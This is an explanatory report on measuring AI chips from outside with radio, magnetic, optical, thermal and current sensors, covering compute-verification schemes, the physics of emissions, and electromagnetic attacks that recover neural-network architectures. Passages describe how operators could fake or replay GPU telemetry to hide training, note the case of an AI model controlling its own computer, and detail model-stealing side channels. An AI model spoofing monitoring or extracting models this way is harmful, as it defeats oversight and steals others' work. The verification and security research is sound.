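# Recording Running AI Chips with Radio-Frequency, Optical and Quantum Sensors

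## What would it mean to record an AI chip from outside, and who has proposed it?

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Like all electronic circuits, GPUs work by moving electric charge, which produces magnetic and electric fields, radio waves, heat and a little light. Security researchers call such a by-product a side channel when it carries information about the computation. Recording an AI chip from outside means measuring these by-products without using the software on the chip. Sensors are placed over the chip, beside it or around its power cable, and their output is stored as a trace, which is a signal over time.

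Researchers have proposed recording chips from outside for three purposes, which need very different instruments. The first is to check what a chip's owner uses it for, such as whether a company that promised only to serve a finished model is secretly training a new one. One signal from the whole chip may be enough for that. The second is to find a short circuit, which takes fine spatial detail, but a slow camera will do because the fault stays in place. The third is to understand a model, which takes both speed and fine detail because the numbers of interest can change a billion times a second, in circuits with features tens of nanometres across or smaller.

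### How a GPU runs a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers and passes the list through a few dozen layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by tables of stored numbers, the weights, which training has set and which define the model. The numbers that the model computes along the way, while it processes an input, are its activations. One step of a layer looks like this:

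yᵢ = f( Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ )

Here x is the list of activations going in, W is the table of weights, f is a simple function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and y is the list of activations coming out. Layers also contain a step called attention, which combines information from different tokens, but it too consists largely of multiplying blocks of numbers, so nearly all the computation is multiplication and addition.

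The weights do not fit on the die, the piece of silicon that carries the processor's circuits. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, but the die can hold only tens of megabytes. The weights are therefore stored in memory chips next to the die, inside the same package. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU, has 141 gigabytes of this memory.

To run a layer, the die loads a block of that layer's weights into small, fast memories, along with the activations from the previous layer. Tensor cores, the circuits that multiply blocks of numbers and do most of a model's arithmetic, then multiply and add. Other circuits apply f. The results become the input to the next layer, whose weights overwrite the old ones. After the last layer, the software picks the next token, appends it to the text and starts again at the first layer. The H200's memory delivers about 4.8 terabytes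 a second, so the 16 gigabytes take at least 3.3 milliseconds to reach the die. In a model with 32 layers, that is about a tenth of a millisecond per layer.

The rhythm depends on what the model is doing. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* distinguishes prefill, when the GPU processes a prompt, from decode, when it generates an answer. During prefill, the GPU processes all the prompt's tokens together, in large multiplications that keep its arithmetic circuits busy. During decode, it processes one token per request at a time, and its speed is limited by the speed of the memory.

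Recording an AI chip from outside is difficult because the same circuits serve every layer of the model. Researchers can scan a brain for activity in a particular place because neurons stay where they are, but an activation in a model's twentieth layer has no fixed place on the die. It exists briefly in whichever circuits received that block of work, and the next run may use different ones. A physical record would need precise timing as well as position, and whoever read it would need to know how the software had divided up the work.

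### Software readings and why some researchers distrust them

Researchers today get activations through software. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, did this with Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model so large that it needs several GPUs. Its engineers copied the activations at the points where GPUs sharing a layer have to synchronise, which spared them much of the work of dealing with the serving software's internals. Software copies like this are exact and identify the layer, token and position in the list for every number, which no physical sensor has come close to doing.

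Rahman and Tajdari (2026) also used software readings, though coarser ones, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Once a second, they read nine counters from Nvidia's management library, NVML, including power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory in use. They trained a classifier on these readings that separated ML training from other work with 98% accuracy. For 49 workloads on a desktop machine, they also checked the reported power against a simple external sensor, a smart plug at the wall.

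The main argument for sensing the chip physically is that the operator controls the software that reads its counters. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) makes this argument most directly. The operator could report values that nobody measured, or replay the readings of a permitted job while a hidden one runs, and a better classifier would not help against either. Rahman and Tajdari accept that, against an operator who owns the machines, their results hold only if some hardware protection stops the operator from switching off the counters, altering them or feeding in false ones.

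How much this matters depends on the adversary. A customer who rents time on someone else's GPU controls the programs they run on it but not the host system, so the cloud provider can read the counters without trusting the customer. The argument applies when the suspect party owns the machine or malware has taken it over. It would also apply to an AI model that had gained control of the computer it runs on, though the papers on checking AI chips concern human operators.

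A sensor can read the signal independently of the operator, but the operator still decides what the GPU runs and can make a training program resemble something else, though this slows it down. Gargiulo and Kulp note that an auditor would also need physical access to the hardware, tamper-resistant equipment and probably a continuous presence on site. Their probe measures only supply current, at millions of samples a second, whereas NVML reports many quantities slowly.

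Some researchers have looked for a middle way that does not involve a sensor. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, generate timing and memory measurements on the GPU that reflect real activity and do not depend on trusted firmware or the vendor's counters. *Reverse engineering the memory layout of GPU inference* describes a related effort, under the name *structural interpretability*, which uses the machine's raw performance events to reconstruct how a running model's data is laid out in memory. The project is unusual in using by-products of computation to learn about the model's structure.

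### Images of memory and the emissions of small devices

In the oldest and most ambitious proposal, *Reading What Machines “Think”*, Prezioso, Croce and Zanzotto (2011) challenged nanotechnologists to build an instrument that would take images of a chip's memory while the chip works. Prezioso was a physicist at the University of L'Aquila, and Croce and Zanzotto were computer scientists at Tor Vergata in Rome. Their idea was based on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a brain-scanning method neuroscientists use to try to infer a mental task from a pattern of activity. By "activation state" they meant the ones and zeros in an ordinary computer's memory, not the activations of a neural network. The "thoughts" were programs that sorted lists or compared strings.

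They were first interested in brains. A neuroscientist knows the task and sees the image, but does not know how the brain gets from the task to the image. In a computer, that process is known too, so a computer is a good test of whether the method works at all. They also proposed using the method to detect malicious software and the "intentions of hostile computers", and to test critical chips in operation.

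They gave two reasons for not having a program copy the memory. The operating system may refuse access, and the program itself occupies memory and so disturbs what it records. An external instrument would avoid both problems, but it would have to resolve the nanometre-scale tracks and capacitors that hold single bits, without exerting any mechanical or electromagnetic influence on the chip. The closest existing technique they could name was atomic force microscopy, which moves a fine tip across a surface and examines one small area at a time. A square centimetre packed with objects one to ten nanometres across would contain between a trillion and a hundred trillion of them.

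Prezioso and colleagues stated that no such instrument existed. Their evidence came from earlier software work in which Croce and Zanzotto had turned memory dumps into images, and a classifier then identified the type of program correctly more than 80% of the time. They also blurred some images by merging squares of ten by ten pixels, which corresponds to a resolution of about 0.1 micrometres, and judged that resolution poor for their purposes. Even the blurred test overstated how well the method would work on a physical chip. Neighbouring pixels in a dump belong together logically, but a chip scatters one program's data over many places, so a blurred physical image would mix bits from unrelated programs. The experiment supports the claim that memory contents differ recognisably between types of program, but gives no evidence that anyone could obtain such images from a chip.

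Four years later, in September 2015, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began funding a more modest version, which produced working hardware. The programme, Leveraging the Analog Domain for Security (LADS), had a budget of $36 million, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in OODA Loop's *Cybersecurity* (2016). It covered small embedded and internet-connected devices, which often cannot run elaborate security software. DARPA's *LADS* page lists electromagnetic emissions, sound, power fluctuations and heat as the signals of interest. A separate monitor was to use these signals to confirm which software was running and, at best, which instruction the device was executing or which part of memory it was accessing.

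Trail of Bits, a security firm that took part in the programme, argued in *Published Research* that security logic stays vulnerable as long as it runs on the same computing unit as the compromised software. Angelos Keromytis, who ran the programme, told Bloomberg that "there's no way for the malware to directly reach through air" to the monitor. Auditors of AI chips now cite the same motive for monitoring from outside.

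*Computational Activity Monitoring by Externally Leveraging Involuntary Analog Signals (CAMELIA)* (Zajic, Prvulovic and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail a LADS project that ran at Georgia Tech and Northrop Grumman from 2016 to 2020. The team designed and built arrays of disc-shaped antennas for frequencies around 1.03 gigahertz and used them to detect malware, with and without a clear line of sight to the device. These arrays come closest to a radio-frequency array aimed at processors, but their multiple antennas were used to pick up a weak signal at long range and produced no map of the chip.

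Any later attempt to follow a program on a GPU would probably start from something like the project's method. The team first ran the program with extra marker code, which let them cut the recorded signal at known points and build a library of signal pieces, each tied to a stretch of code. They then compared the signal from a monitored run with the library, piece by piece, and reconstructed the path the program had taken. For single instructions, they wrote small test programs, recorded a signature for each instruction, grouped instructions by similarity and built templates for short sequences.

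DARPA now lists the programme as complete. Its results apply only partly to AI. On an embedded device, the sequence of instructions reveals much about what the device is doing. But a language model runs nearly the same instructions for two different prompts of the same length, with different numbers. Instruction tracking on a GPU might therefore identify the operation under way but miss the activations.

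Another LADS team, at George Mason University's Center for Assurance Research and Engineering, put more emphasis on spatial detail. Its *LADS Project* aimed to combine sensors of "high spatial discrimination" with algorithms that strengthen the wanted signal and reject interference. It also focused on embedded devices, and its purpose was to detect attackers.

### Checking what AI chips do

Interest in external sensors for AI chips comes mostly from people who think about arms control. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the RAND research institute, Baker, Kulp and colleagues asked how rival states could check each other's large-scale use of AI. One of their six layers of verification uses sensors outside the chip to log power draw, temperature and electromagnetic measurements, and separate trusted chips to analyse the data.

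They prefer separate devices for practical as well as security reasons. If the same chip runs the model and verifies what it runs, a flaw in the security features may force a state to replace millions of chips. A sensor can be added to existing chips, and its designers can keep it simple and let both sides inspect it. Inspection matters because a sensor in a rival's data centre could also be used to spy.

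The sensors would support what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The inspected party declares its work, trusted computers re-run samples of it to see whether the declaration is true, and the sensors establish whether the declared work adds up to everything the chips did. The simplest version counts the hours during which chips were active and compares them with

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

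where utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Suppose a chip can perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour at its peak and a well-run training job reaches half of that. A declared run of 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations then explains one million chip-hours. If the power meters show 1.3 million, the owner has 300,000 to explain. The inspector has to assume high utilisation, since an owner who ran the declared job more efficiently than assumed would have spare hours for hidden work. An honest but inefficient owner may then fail the test.

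A more direct method estimates the operations from the power itself:

total operations = ∫ P(t) × (operations per joule at time t) dt

with P(t) as the measured power. The trouble is in the bracket. Operations per joule depend on the type of arithmetic, the traffic to memory, the clock speed, the temperature and the cooling, and Baker and colleagues suggest that further measurements, perhaps magnetic ones, could help to pin the value down. The remaining option is to match the detailed physical signature of each chip over time, such as its pattern of power draw, against the signature that the declared work ought to have. An owner might try to squeeze the work into fewer hours while keeping the signature intact, and they list this as an attack that still needs study.

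All of this was a plan, and Baker and colleagues list designing suitable sensors, or identifying existing ones, among the open research problems. They warn that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, so the method suits agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share. For narrow error margins, states might need a sensor on every data-centre chip, or millions of sensors in total. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less exact.

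Gabriel Kulp, a co-author of that paper, runs Intelligence Security Laboratories, a nonprofit that studies how to secure AI data centres, and mentors researchers through MATS, a training programme for AI safety research. Since that paper, Kulp has worked with a data-centre GPU that has an oscilloscope on its power supply and an electromagnetic probe near the die. The same programming notebook runs the model and reads the sensors, so a researcher can match each reading to the code that was executing.

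The project's stated aim is to find attacks in order to learn what needs defending. Kulp wants to show that prompts, responses or weights can leak from a GPU in surprising ways. For example, mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, so an observer who could tell from radio emissions or power fluctuations which sub-networks were active might be able to guess the tokens. Of the current rigs, this one comes closest to capturing the contents of a computation, though Kulp is trying to recover the text rather than explain how the model produced it.

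Another instrumented GPU, an H200 at the engineering firm Amodo Design, is used for verification research. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that responds to changes in the current passing through it, around the GPU's supply cables and could distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 at the same firm to check an operator's declared workload against the signal.

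Robi Rahman, whose telemetry study depended on the counters being free of tampering, is now adding sensors that could catch tampering. In a proposal on the funding platform Manifund, Rahman explains that an evader could exploit weaknesses in Nvidia's software or in the operating system to insert false readings. The planned rig will monitor six RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model, with a thermal camera, six microphones and an ultrasonic one, twelve temperature sensors, twelve Hall effect sensors for magnetic fields and a Rogowski coil. At the listed prices, the sensors and the converter and small computer that read them cost about $1,260, compared with about $11,200 for the machines they monitor. The project has approval for funding, and a research fellow is building the rig. With two dozen small sensors spread over six cards, it will record the condition of components but provide little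 information about where activity occurs on a die.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft posted for criticism, relies on network taps that record the data passing between machines. It uses analog sensors only to detect illicit radio or acoustic transmissions out of the facility, not to monitor computation. The draft argues that compute totals, or the split between training and ordinary use, reveal little about compliance with rules on which model may run and for what purpose, so an inspector would need evidence that identifies each pass through a model. This is a serious objection to power meters and single probes. A far more detailed physical record might answer it, but would depend on new, unvalidated technology, which the draft rules out because a treaty might have to come into force within months.

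### Arrays over a chip

Some existing instruments map a working chip in fine detail to find faults. The best developed use diamond with nitrogen-vacancy (NV) centres, defects whose fluorescence depends on the local magnetic field. A quantum diamond microscope consists of a layer of NV centres over the circuit and a camera above. University of Maryland's *QTC Researchers Combine QDM and ML to Noninvasively Probe an Integrated Circuit* describes how Ronald Walsworth's group combined such a microscope with machine learning and imaged a whole field of view at once, which is faster than scanning. SemiWiki reports that the company QuantumDiamonds has installed a production system at Eurofins EAG Labs in Sunnyvale, California, where engineers use it to locate shorts, leakage and broken connections in advanced chips.

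*Diamond-neural-network magnetic sensors for ultrafast circuit fault detection and identification* (2025) describes a design for an array of diamond magnetic sensors, each with an adjustable response, that together classify faults on a circuit board without touching it. The "neural network" in the title is the sensor array, not the object being tested.

Nobody appears to have published a proposal, design or prototype for placing an array of quantum dots, photonic sensors or diamond sensors over an AI processor to understand the model running on it. Quantum dots are a natural candidate because they are nanometre-scale semiconductor structures that respond to electric fields. Imaging is nonetheless a common metaphor for studying models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described the goal of interpretability, the study of how models work inside, as the equivalent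 of a highly precise MRI for AI. The research he is describing reads activations through software.

The closest published match is a proposal to record human brains rather than AI chips. *Idea NV centers for brain interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes recording the brain's magnetic fields with arrays of diamond sensors at room temperature. The post estimates that a single sensor might pick up several hundred neurons firing together.

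## What physical signals does a working chip give off?

All these signals begin when a transistor switches. A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and a logic gate is a small group of transistors that sets the voltage of an output wire, high for a 1 and low for a 0. To change a 0 to a 1, the gate connects the wire to the power supply, and charge flows in until the wire reaches the supply voltage. To change the 1 back to a 0, the gate connects the wire to ground, and the charge drains away. Each change causes a current that lasts picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

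The amount of charge that moves depends on the capacitance C of the wire and the transistors attached to it. A plausible value for a gate with a short wire is one femtofarad (10⁻¹⁵ farads). At a supply voltage V of 0.7 volts, the charge is CV, or about 4,400 electrons. If it arrives in 10 picoseconds, the average current is 70 microamps. The supply delivers an energy of CV², about half a femtojoule. Half of that energy becomes heat while the wire charges, and nearly all the rest becomes heat when the wire discharges.

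Adding up all the gates on a chip gives the standard formula for switching power:

P = αCV²f

Here C is the total capacitance of the chip's logic, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency, the number of cycles per second. The activity factor α is the fraction of the capacitance that switches in an average cycle, counting a charge and the following discharge as one switch. A chip also draws static power whether or not it is computing, mainly because current leaks through transistors that are supposed to be off.

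Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi (2026), in *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers*, report that modern processors run at about 0.6 to 0.8 volts and expect their current to reach 2,000 amps or more by 2028. Suppose a GPU uses 500 watts for switching, at 0.7 volts and 1.5 gigahertz. The formula gives αC = 0.68 microfarads, equivalent to 680 million one-femtofarad gates switching every cycle.

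### Why the energy depends on the data

The design of the chip fixes C, and V and f change slowly compared with the computation. But α depends on the numbers the chip is processing, because a wire that carries the same bit twice in a row does not charge or discharge. If an eight-bit register changes from 00001111 to 00001110, one bit flips. If it changes to 11110000 instead, all eight flip, and the register uses about eight times as much energy on its output wires.

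The effect of data values on energy use is easy to measure on a GPU. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ran the same matrix multiplication on an Nvidia A100 with six kinds of numbers. These included all zeros, uniformly random values, values from a bell curve that imitated a real model's weights and activations, and a checkerboard of two opposite bit patterns designed to flip every bit of an input register at every step. With the number format and memory traffic held fixed, the numbers that used the most energy took 1.88 times as much per operation as all zeros, which used the least. The number format had a much larger effect, with a 13.5-fold difference between the formats that used the most and least energy.

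The ranking of the six is less encouraging for reading activations from power. Random values, model-like values and the checkerboard all used about the same energy, although random values flip only about half the register's bits and the checkerboard flips all of them. Zeros and very repetitive data used much less. Two ordinary sets of activations might therefore differ little in total energy, even if every number in them is different.

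Bhalachandra and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, found that energy depends less on the values in a matrix than on how they change from one row or column to the next. Power dropped sharply when they replaced random entries with a single nonzero value. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that in their test with 16,384 by 16,384 matrices, an A100 drew 67% more average power and ran about 4% slower with random values than with fixed ones. It also cites work by Gregersen and colleagues, who found power changes approaching 40% on an A100, so the size of the effect evidently depends on which values are compared.

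Energy use also depends on the order in which the hardware processes the numbers. In a simulated neural-network accelerator, *Improving Efficiency in Neural Network Accelerator Using Operands Hamming Distance optimization* (2020) found a strong linear relation between energy and the number of bit flips in the sequence of weights. In a small worked example, rearranging the weight matrix halved the flips without changing the result. Someone trying to infer the numbers from energy measurements would therefore also need to know the order in which the hardware processed them.

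### Magnetic and electric fields

Every current has a magnetic field around it. For a long straight wire, the strength of the field is

B = μ₀I / (2πr)

where I is the current, r is the distance from the wire and μ₀ is a constant, 4π × 10⁻⁷ tesla-metres per amp. A current of 1 milliamp gives 20 microtesla at a distance of 10 micrometres, a little under half the strength of the Earth's field. At 1 millimetre it gives 0.2 microtesla.

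A real circuit is harder to sense from a distance, because the current has to return to its source. Chips have ground wires close to their supply wires, and the return current in them flows the other way, so its field points the other way too. If the return wire lies a distance d behind the first one, as seen from the sensor, the combined field is

B = (μ₀I / 2π) × (1/r − 1/(r + d))

When r is much larger than d, this is close to μ₀Id / (2πr²), so doubling the distance cuts the field to a quarter instead of a half. If the return wire is 5 micrometres behind the wire in the example, the field at 10 micrometres falls from 20 to 6.7 microtesla. At 1 millimetre, it falls from 0.2 microtesla to 1 nanotesla because the return current cancels 99.5% of it. Moving the sensor from 10 micrometres to 1 millimetre weakens the measured field by a factor of 100 with the single wire and about 6,700 with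 the pair.

Some designers use this cancellation as a defence. *From the Two-Capacitor Paradox to Electromagnetic Side-Channel Mitigation in Digital Circuits* (2025) describes multipole routing, which arranges the currents within the metal layers to make a chip harder to attack through its emissions.

The magnetic fields measured over a working chip are in the range the wire formula suggests. Turner, Langellier and colleagues (2020), in *Magnetic Field Fingerprinting of Integrated Circuit Activity with a Quantum Diamond Microscope*, programmed a chip with ring oscillators, small loops of three gates that switch continuously. They removed the packaging and placed a diamond sensor 5 to 10 micrometres above the top metal layer. The field reached about 15 microtesla with 200 oscillators running and about 0.2 microtesla with one. By the wire formula, 0.2 microtesla at 10 micrometres corresponds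 to about 10 microamps. This estimate is rough because the wires were 21 micrometres wide. The fields were steady and were measured over minutes. The gates switched at different moments, and their brief current pulses merged into a constant supply current before reaching the top layer.

A chip's magnetic field has components from zero frequency to tens of gigahertz. The average supply current produces a steady field, the repeating parts of a program add components from kilohertz to hundreds of megahertz, and the clock adds a strong one at a gigahertz or more. The 10-picosecond pulse from a single gate has components up to tens of gigahertz, but these are strong only very close to the gate.

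Electric fields come from voltages, so a wire that holds a steady 1 keeps its electric field even though it carries almost no current and has almost no magnetic field. In principle, an electric sensor could therefore read the state of a circuit when it is not switching. The fields are also strong at close range. Two wires 35 nanometres apart, with 0.7 volts between them, have a field of 20 million volts per metre in the gap.

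Electric fields have limited reach because their lines end on the nearest conductor, and a data wire has metal on all sides. A dense grid of supply and ground wires above it stays at nearly constant voltage and screens whatever is beneath. Below the wire, the silicon conducts well enough to screen much of the field. Outside the die, most of the remaining electric field comes from large conductors whose voltage fluctuates, such as the supply grid and the connections to the board.

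### Radio waves

A changing current also emits radio waves. Very close to the chip, though, an antenna mostly picks up the circuit's magnetic and electric fields, which weaken with distance much faster than a radio wave does. This region, called the near field, extends to roughly a sixth of a wavelength. At 1 gigahertz that is about 5 centimetres, so a probe resting on a processor is a near-field sensor even if people call it an antenna. The die radiates poorly because it is small compared with the wavelength, and longer conductors, such as board traces and cables, radiate better.

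Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Per-Core Leakage*, explain how the activity of a processor gets into its radio emissions. At each tick of the clock, many gates draw current together, and this produces an emission at the clock frequency near the wires that supply the core. When the core draws more current, the emission becomes stronger, in the same way that an AM radio signal carries sound in the strength of a steady wave. A loop of instructions that takes T seconds then adds lines to the spectrum at

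f = f_clock ± n/T, for n = 1, 2, 3, …

One of their test loops took 17 clock cycles. At a clock speed of 1.5 gigahertz, its lines would be about 88 megahertz apart. If the loop's length varies slightly, the lines widen into bumps. Irregular work produces only a broad hump with few distinctive features.

The same pattern of lines appeared at the capacitors on the core's power supply as at the die, which is good evidence that the emission follows supply current. On a four-core Raspberry Pi, the signal was strongest near each core's own supply wires, and carefully placed probes could largely separate the cores' signals. This spatial detail is useful, but each core contains a huge number of transistors.

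An antenna near a working chip receives little power. In *Sensing CPU voltage noise through Electromagnetic Emanations* (2018), Hadjilambrou, Das and colleagues held a square loop antenna with 3-centimetre sides near a processor and measured tens of nanowatts between 10 and 200 megahertz. The processor was running a program that an automated search had designed to make the supply voltage fluctuate as much as possible, so ordinary software would probably produce a weaker signal. A laboratory receiver can easily detect tens of nanowatts, but it is hard to tell which of the chip's many circuits produced the signal.

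### Light and heat

A switching transistor occasionally emits light. While current flows through it, the electric field inside accelerates some electrons until they have enough energy to release a photon. *Picosecond imaging of signal propagation in integrated circuits* (Frohmann, Dietz and colleagues, 2017) gives a rate of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ photons per electron, with most of the light in the near infrared, at wavelengths of 1,000 to 1,500 nanometres. Metal wiring blocks almost all of this light at the front of the die. Silicon lets much of it through to the back, but absorption and reflection at the surface still reduce the number of photons that escape by a factor of about 100.

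For the gate with 4,400 electrons, these figures mean that one photon leaves the die for every 230 to 23,000 switches. The rate on a current GPU is probably lower, because modern chips run at low voltage. Bahgat Shehata, Stellari and Song of IBM report in *Superconducting Single‑Photon Detector Enables Time‑Resolved Emission Testing of Low‑Voltage Scaled ICs* that emission falls exponentially as the supply voltage drops.

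Outside the die, light still has an advantage over every other signal on this list because it comes from the transistor itself, not from shared supply wires, and the pulse lasts only tens of picoseconds. NIST, the US measurement institute, describes how photon arrival times reveal when transistors switched. A transistor that is off but leaking also gives off a faint continuous glow, so light can show a gate's state as well as its changes. Existing instruments build images by adding photons over many repetitions of the same activity, because one switch almost never yields a photon that a detector can catch.

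Heat, by contrast, is plentiful but carries little detail. Nearly all the electrical energy that enters a chip ends up as heat, so temperature follows power with a delay. In the experiment by Turner and colleagues, each ring oscillator warmed the chip by about 0.0075 °C, and 200 of them warmed it by 1.5 °C. The temperature maps showed no spatial structure because the diamond conducted heat well enough to even out the differences.

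Silicon also spreads heat quickly. Heat crosses a distance L in a time of roughly L²/D, where D, the thermal diffusivity, is about 9 × 10⁻⁵ square metres per second for silicon at room temperature. Crossing 1 millimetre therefore takes about 11 milliseconds. The 8-billion-weight model in the earlier example, at 3.3 milliseconds per token, could produce three tokens in that time. A thermal sensor could show which parts of a die have been busy, but the heat from successive layers of the model would mix.

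### How the signals of single gates merge

Outside the die, every signal except light is a sum over many gates. The signals merge partly in the wiring, which is a stack of metal layers in a modern chip. In the chip that Turner and colleagues imaged, the thick top layers distribute power, the layers below them carry the clock and the input and output lines, and the thinnest layers, at the bottom, carry data. The power wires are therefore closest to a sensor above the chip, and they also carry the most current. Turner and colleagues judged that their measurements probably could not distinguish the fields of the data wires.

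When a gate switches, the voltage regulator that feeds the chip responds far too slowly to supply the charge, so the nearest capacitors supply it instead. Zahner and colleagues describe a chain of charge stores, each faster and smaller than the one before. The regulator handles changes up to about 1 megahertz, capacitors on the board cover roughly 0.1 to 100 megahertz, and capacitors on the chip take over above about 10 megahertz. The conductors between stages have inductance, meaning they resist changes in current, which keeps fast changes from travelling back along the chain.

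The current pulse of a single gate therefore circulates in a tiny loop between the gate and the nearest capacitance. That capacitance refills more slowly from the package, the package from the board, and the board from the regulator. The current in the supply cable is averaged over a microsecond or longer, or at least 1,500 clock cycles at 1.5 gigahertz. It can still show the rhythm of a model whose layers take a tenth of a millisecond each, but not the individual multiplications.

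The power network also distorts the signals it carries. Its capacitance and inductance form a resonator, usually with its highest resonance between 50 and 200 megahertz, and activity that repeats at that rate causes unusually large voltage swings. Hadjilambrou and colleagues fed a test current into their processor's supply at frequencies from 10 to 130 megahertz, in steps of 1 megahertz, and found the largest swings at 65 to 72 megahertz. They then ran a loop that repeated every 60 nanoseconds, or 16.7 million times a second. Its strongest emission was at 66.7 megahertz, four times the loop's rate, because the network resonated there. An observer therefore can't assume that the strongest emission matches the rate at which a program repeats.

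Newer GPU designs may give off weaker board-level fields because they place the regulator directly below the die. In simulations by Zahner and colleagues, moving it there from 50 millimetres away cut the inductance of the supply loop by nearly half. Inductance is magnetic flux per amp, so the same current through that loop would produce about half as much flux. The industry is making this change to save power, not to reduce side channels.

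Even a perfect sensor of total current would have trouble detecting a change in a single gate, because so many gates switch at once. In the 500-watt example, the equivalent of 680 million gates switch in each cycle. If they switched independently, the total would vary randomly by something like 20,000 gates' worth from one cycle to the next, which would hide the change. Averaging over identical runs can reveal it, if someone can repeat the run exactly. Otherwise the sensor has to get close enough to respond to fewer gates.

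The table includes supply current, since a sensor can read it at the cable without going near the die.

| Signal | What it tracks | Frequency range | Reach | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field | Current, mainly in the power wires | Steady to tens of gigahertz | Micrometres for fine detail, centimetres for large blocks | Wire loop, Hall sensor, diamond with NV centres |
| Electric field | Voltage, including the state of an idle wire | Steady to tens of gigahertz | Mostly ends at the nearest metal | Metal tip or plate; quantum dots in principle |
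| Radio waves | Changes in current, especially around the clock frequency | Tens of megahertz to several gigahertz | Centimetres to metres | Antenna and receiver |
| Near-infrared light | Switching and leakage in individual transistors | Pulses of tens of picoseconds | Out through the back of the die | Infrared camera, single-photon detector |
| Heat | Energy use, averaged over time and area | Up to about 100 hertz for millimetre detail | Spreads through the die and into the cooler | Thermal camera, thermometer, diamond with NV centres |
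| Supply current | Power use of the whole chip | Steady to about 1 megahertz | Anywhere along the supply cable | Rogowski coil, current clamp |

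## What have antennas near a GPU revealed about the model running on it?

Experiments with coils and antennas have recovered the architecture of neural networks and some of their weights. A single recording lasting a fraction of a second can reveal most of a network's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. Individual weights are much harder to recover: on GPUs, researchers have needed between ten thousand and twenty million recordings to obtain only small numbers of them. Nearly all of this work is security research into whether someone could steal a company's model.

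### From a changing field to a trace

The simplest magnetic probe is a loop of wire. When the magnetic field through the loop changes, it drives a voltage around the wire:

V = −A × dB/dt

Here A is the area of the loop and B is the field passing through it. If the field oscillates f times a second with a peak strength B₀, the peak voltage is 2πfAB₀. The voltage rises with frequency, and a steady field produces none.

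In the earlier example, a supply wire and its return wire carried 1 milliamp and produced a combined field of 1 nanotesla 1 millimetre away. If that current oscillates a billion times a second, a loop half a millimetre across picks up about 1.2 microvolts. In a standard 50-ohm circuit that covers frequencies up to 1 gigahertz, the random motion of electrons at room temperature adds about 29 microvolts of noise, roughly 24 times the signal. A larger loop would collect more signal but would also add up the field over a larger patch of the chip.

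Close to the chip, researchers usually record the coil's voltage directly with an oscilloscope, at 10 or 20 billion samples a second in the GPU experiments described below. From further away, they use an antenna and a radio receiver. The receiver selects a narrow band of frequencies, often around a clock's emission, and records how the signal strength in that band changes. This requires far fewer samples but misses fast changes. A receiver with a 2-megahertz band cannot resolve changes much shorter than half a microsecond, in which a 2.5-gigahertz GPU clock completes about 1,250 cycles.

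### Layers in a single recording

A GPU normally finishes one step of a network before it starts the next, and its power draw drops briefly in between. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) placed a $3 coil within millimetres of the GPU's power cable and used these drops to divide the recorded signal into steps. They trained a classifier to identify each step from the shape of its signal. From a single query, they could reconstruct networks as deep as ResNet-101, an image-recognition network with 101 layers. They needed to know the size of the input but not its contents.

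Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *CLAIRVOYANCE*, placed an antenna 2 metres from an RTX 2080 graphics card, in some tests on the other side of a drywall partition. The antenna picked up emissions from the card's memory clock, which vary in strength with memory traffic. The researchers could recognise the model's larger layers by eye and estimate each layer's settings from how long it lasted. Short layers looked alike, and small input images produced too little signal. The researchers described the work as preliminary.

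Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) automated this approach in a system called ModelSpy, described in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*. They ran 2,820 network designs on five consumer graphics cards from Nvidia's RTX 30 and 40 series, usually with the antenna 1 metre away. ModelSpy takes one recording, 0.12 seconds long on average, and estimates which type of layer is running at each moment. It then estimates each layer's settings, such as filter size.

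ModelSpy is a neural network, so it needed many labelled examples to train on. Labelling radio recordings is hard work because nothing in them marks where a layer begins. But memory traffic rises and falls in step with the radio signal, and Nvidia's profiling software can record it with the layer boundaries already marked. Xiao and colleagues trained ModelSpy first on the memory traffic of 2,300 designs and then on radio recordings of 260 others, and kept the remaining 260 designs for testing.

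On those unseen designs, ModelSpy identified the correct layer type for 97.6% of time steps and got 94.0% of the layer settings right. The first figure overstates how complete the reconstructions were, because long layers fill most of a recording and a system can label nearly every moment correctly while missing short layers. Xiao and colleagues also counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the predicted list of layers into the true one. These averaged 0.14 per layer, or about one error in every seven layers. The average was 0.20 for ResNet-101 and 0.09 for variants of BERT, an early language model. Maia and colleagues' method averaged 0.49 on the same distant recordings.

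They then trained some of the reconstructed networks from scratch on a standard collection of small images. These networks' accuracy was within about one percentage point of that of the original designs. This is an easy test to pass, because many different designs reach similar accuracy on that collection.

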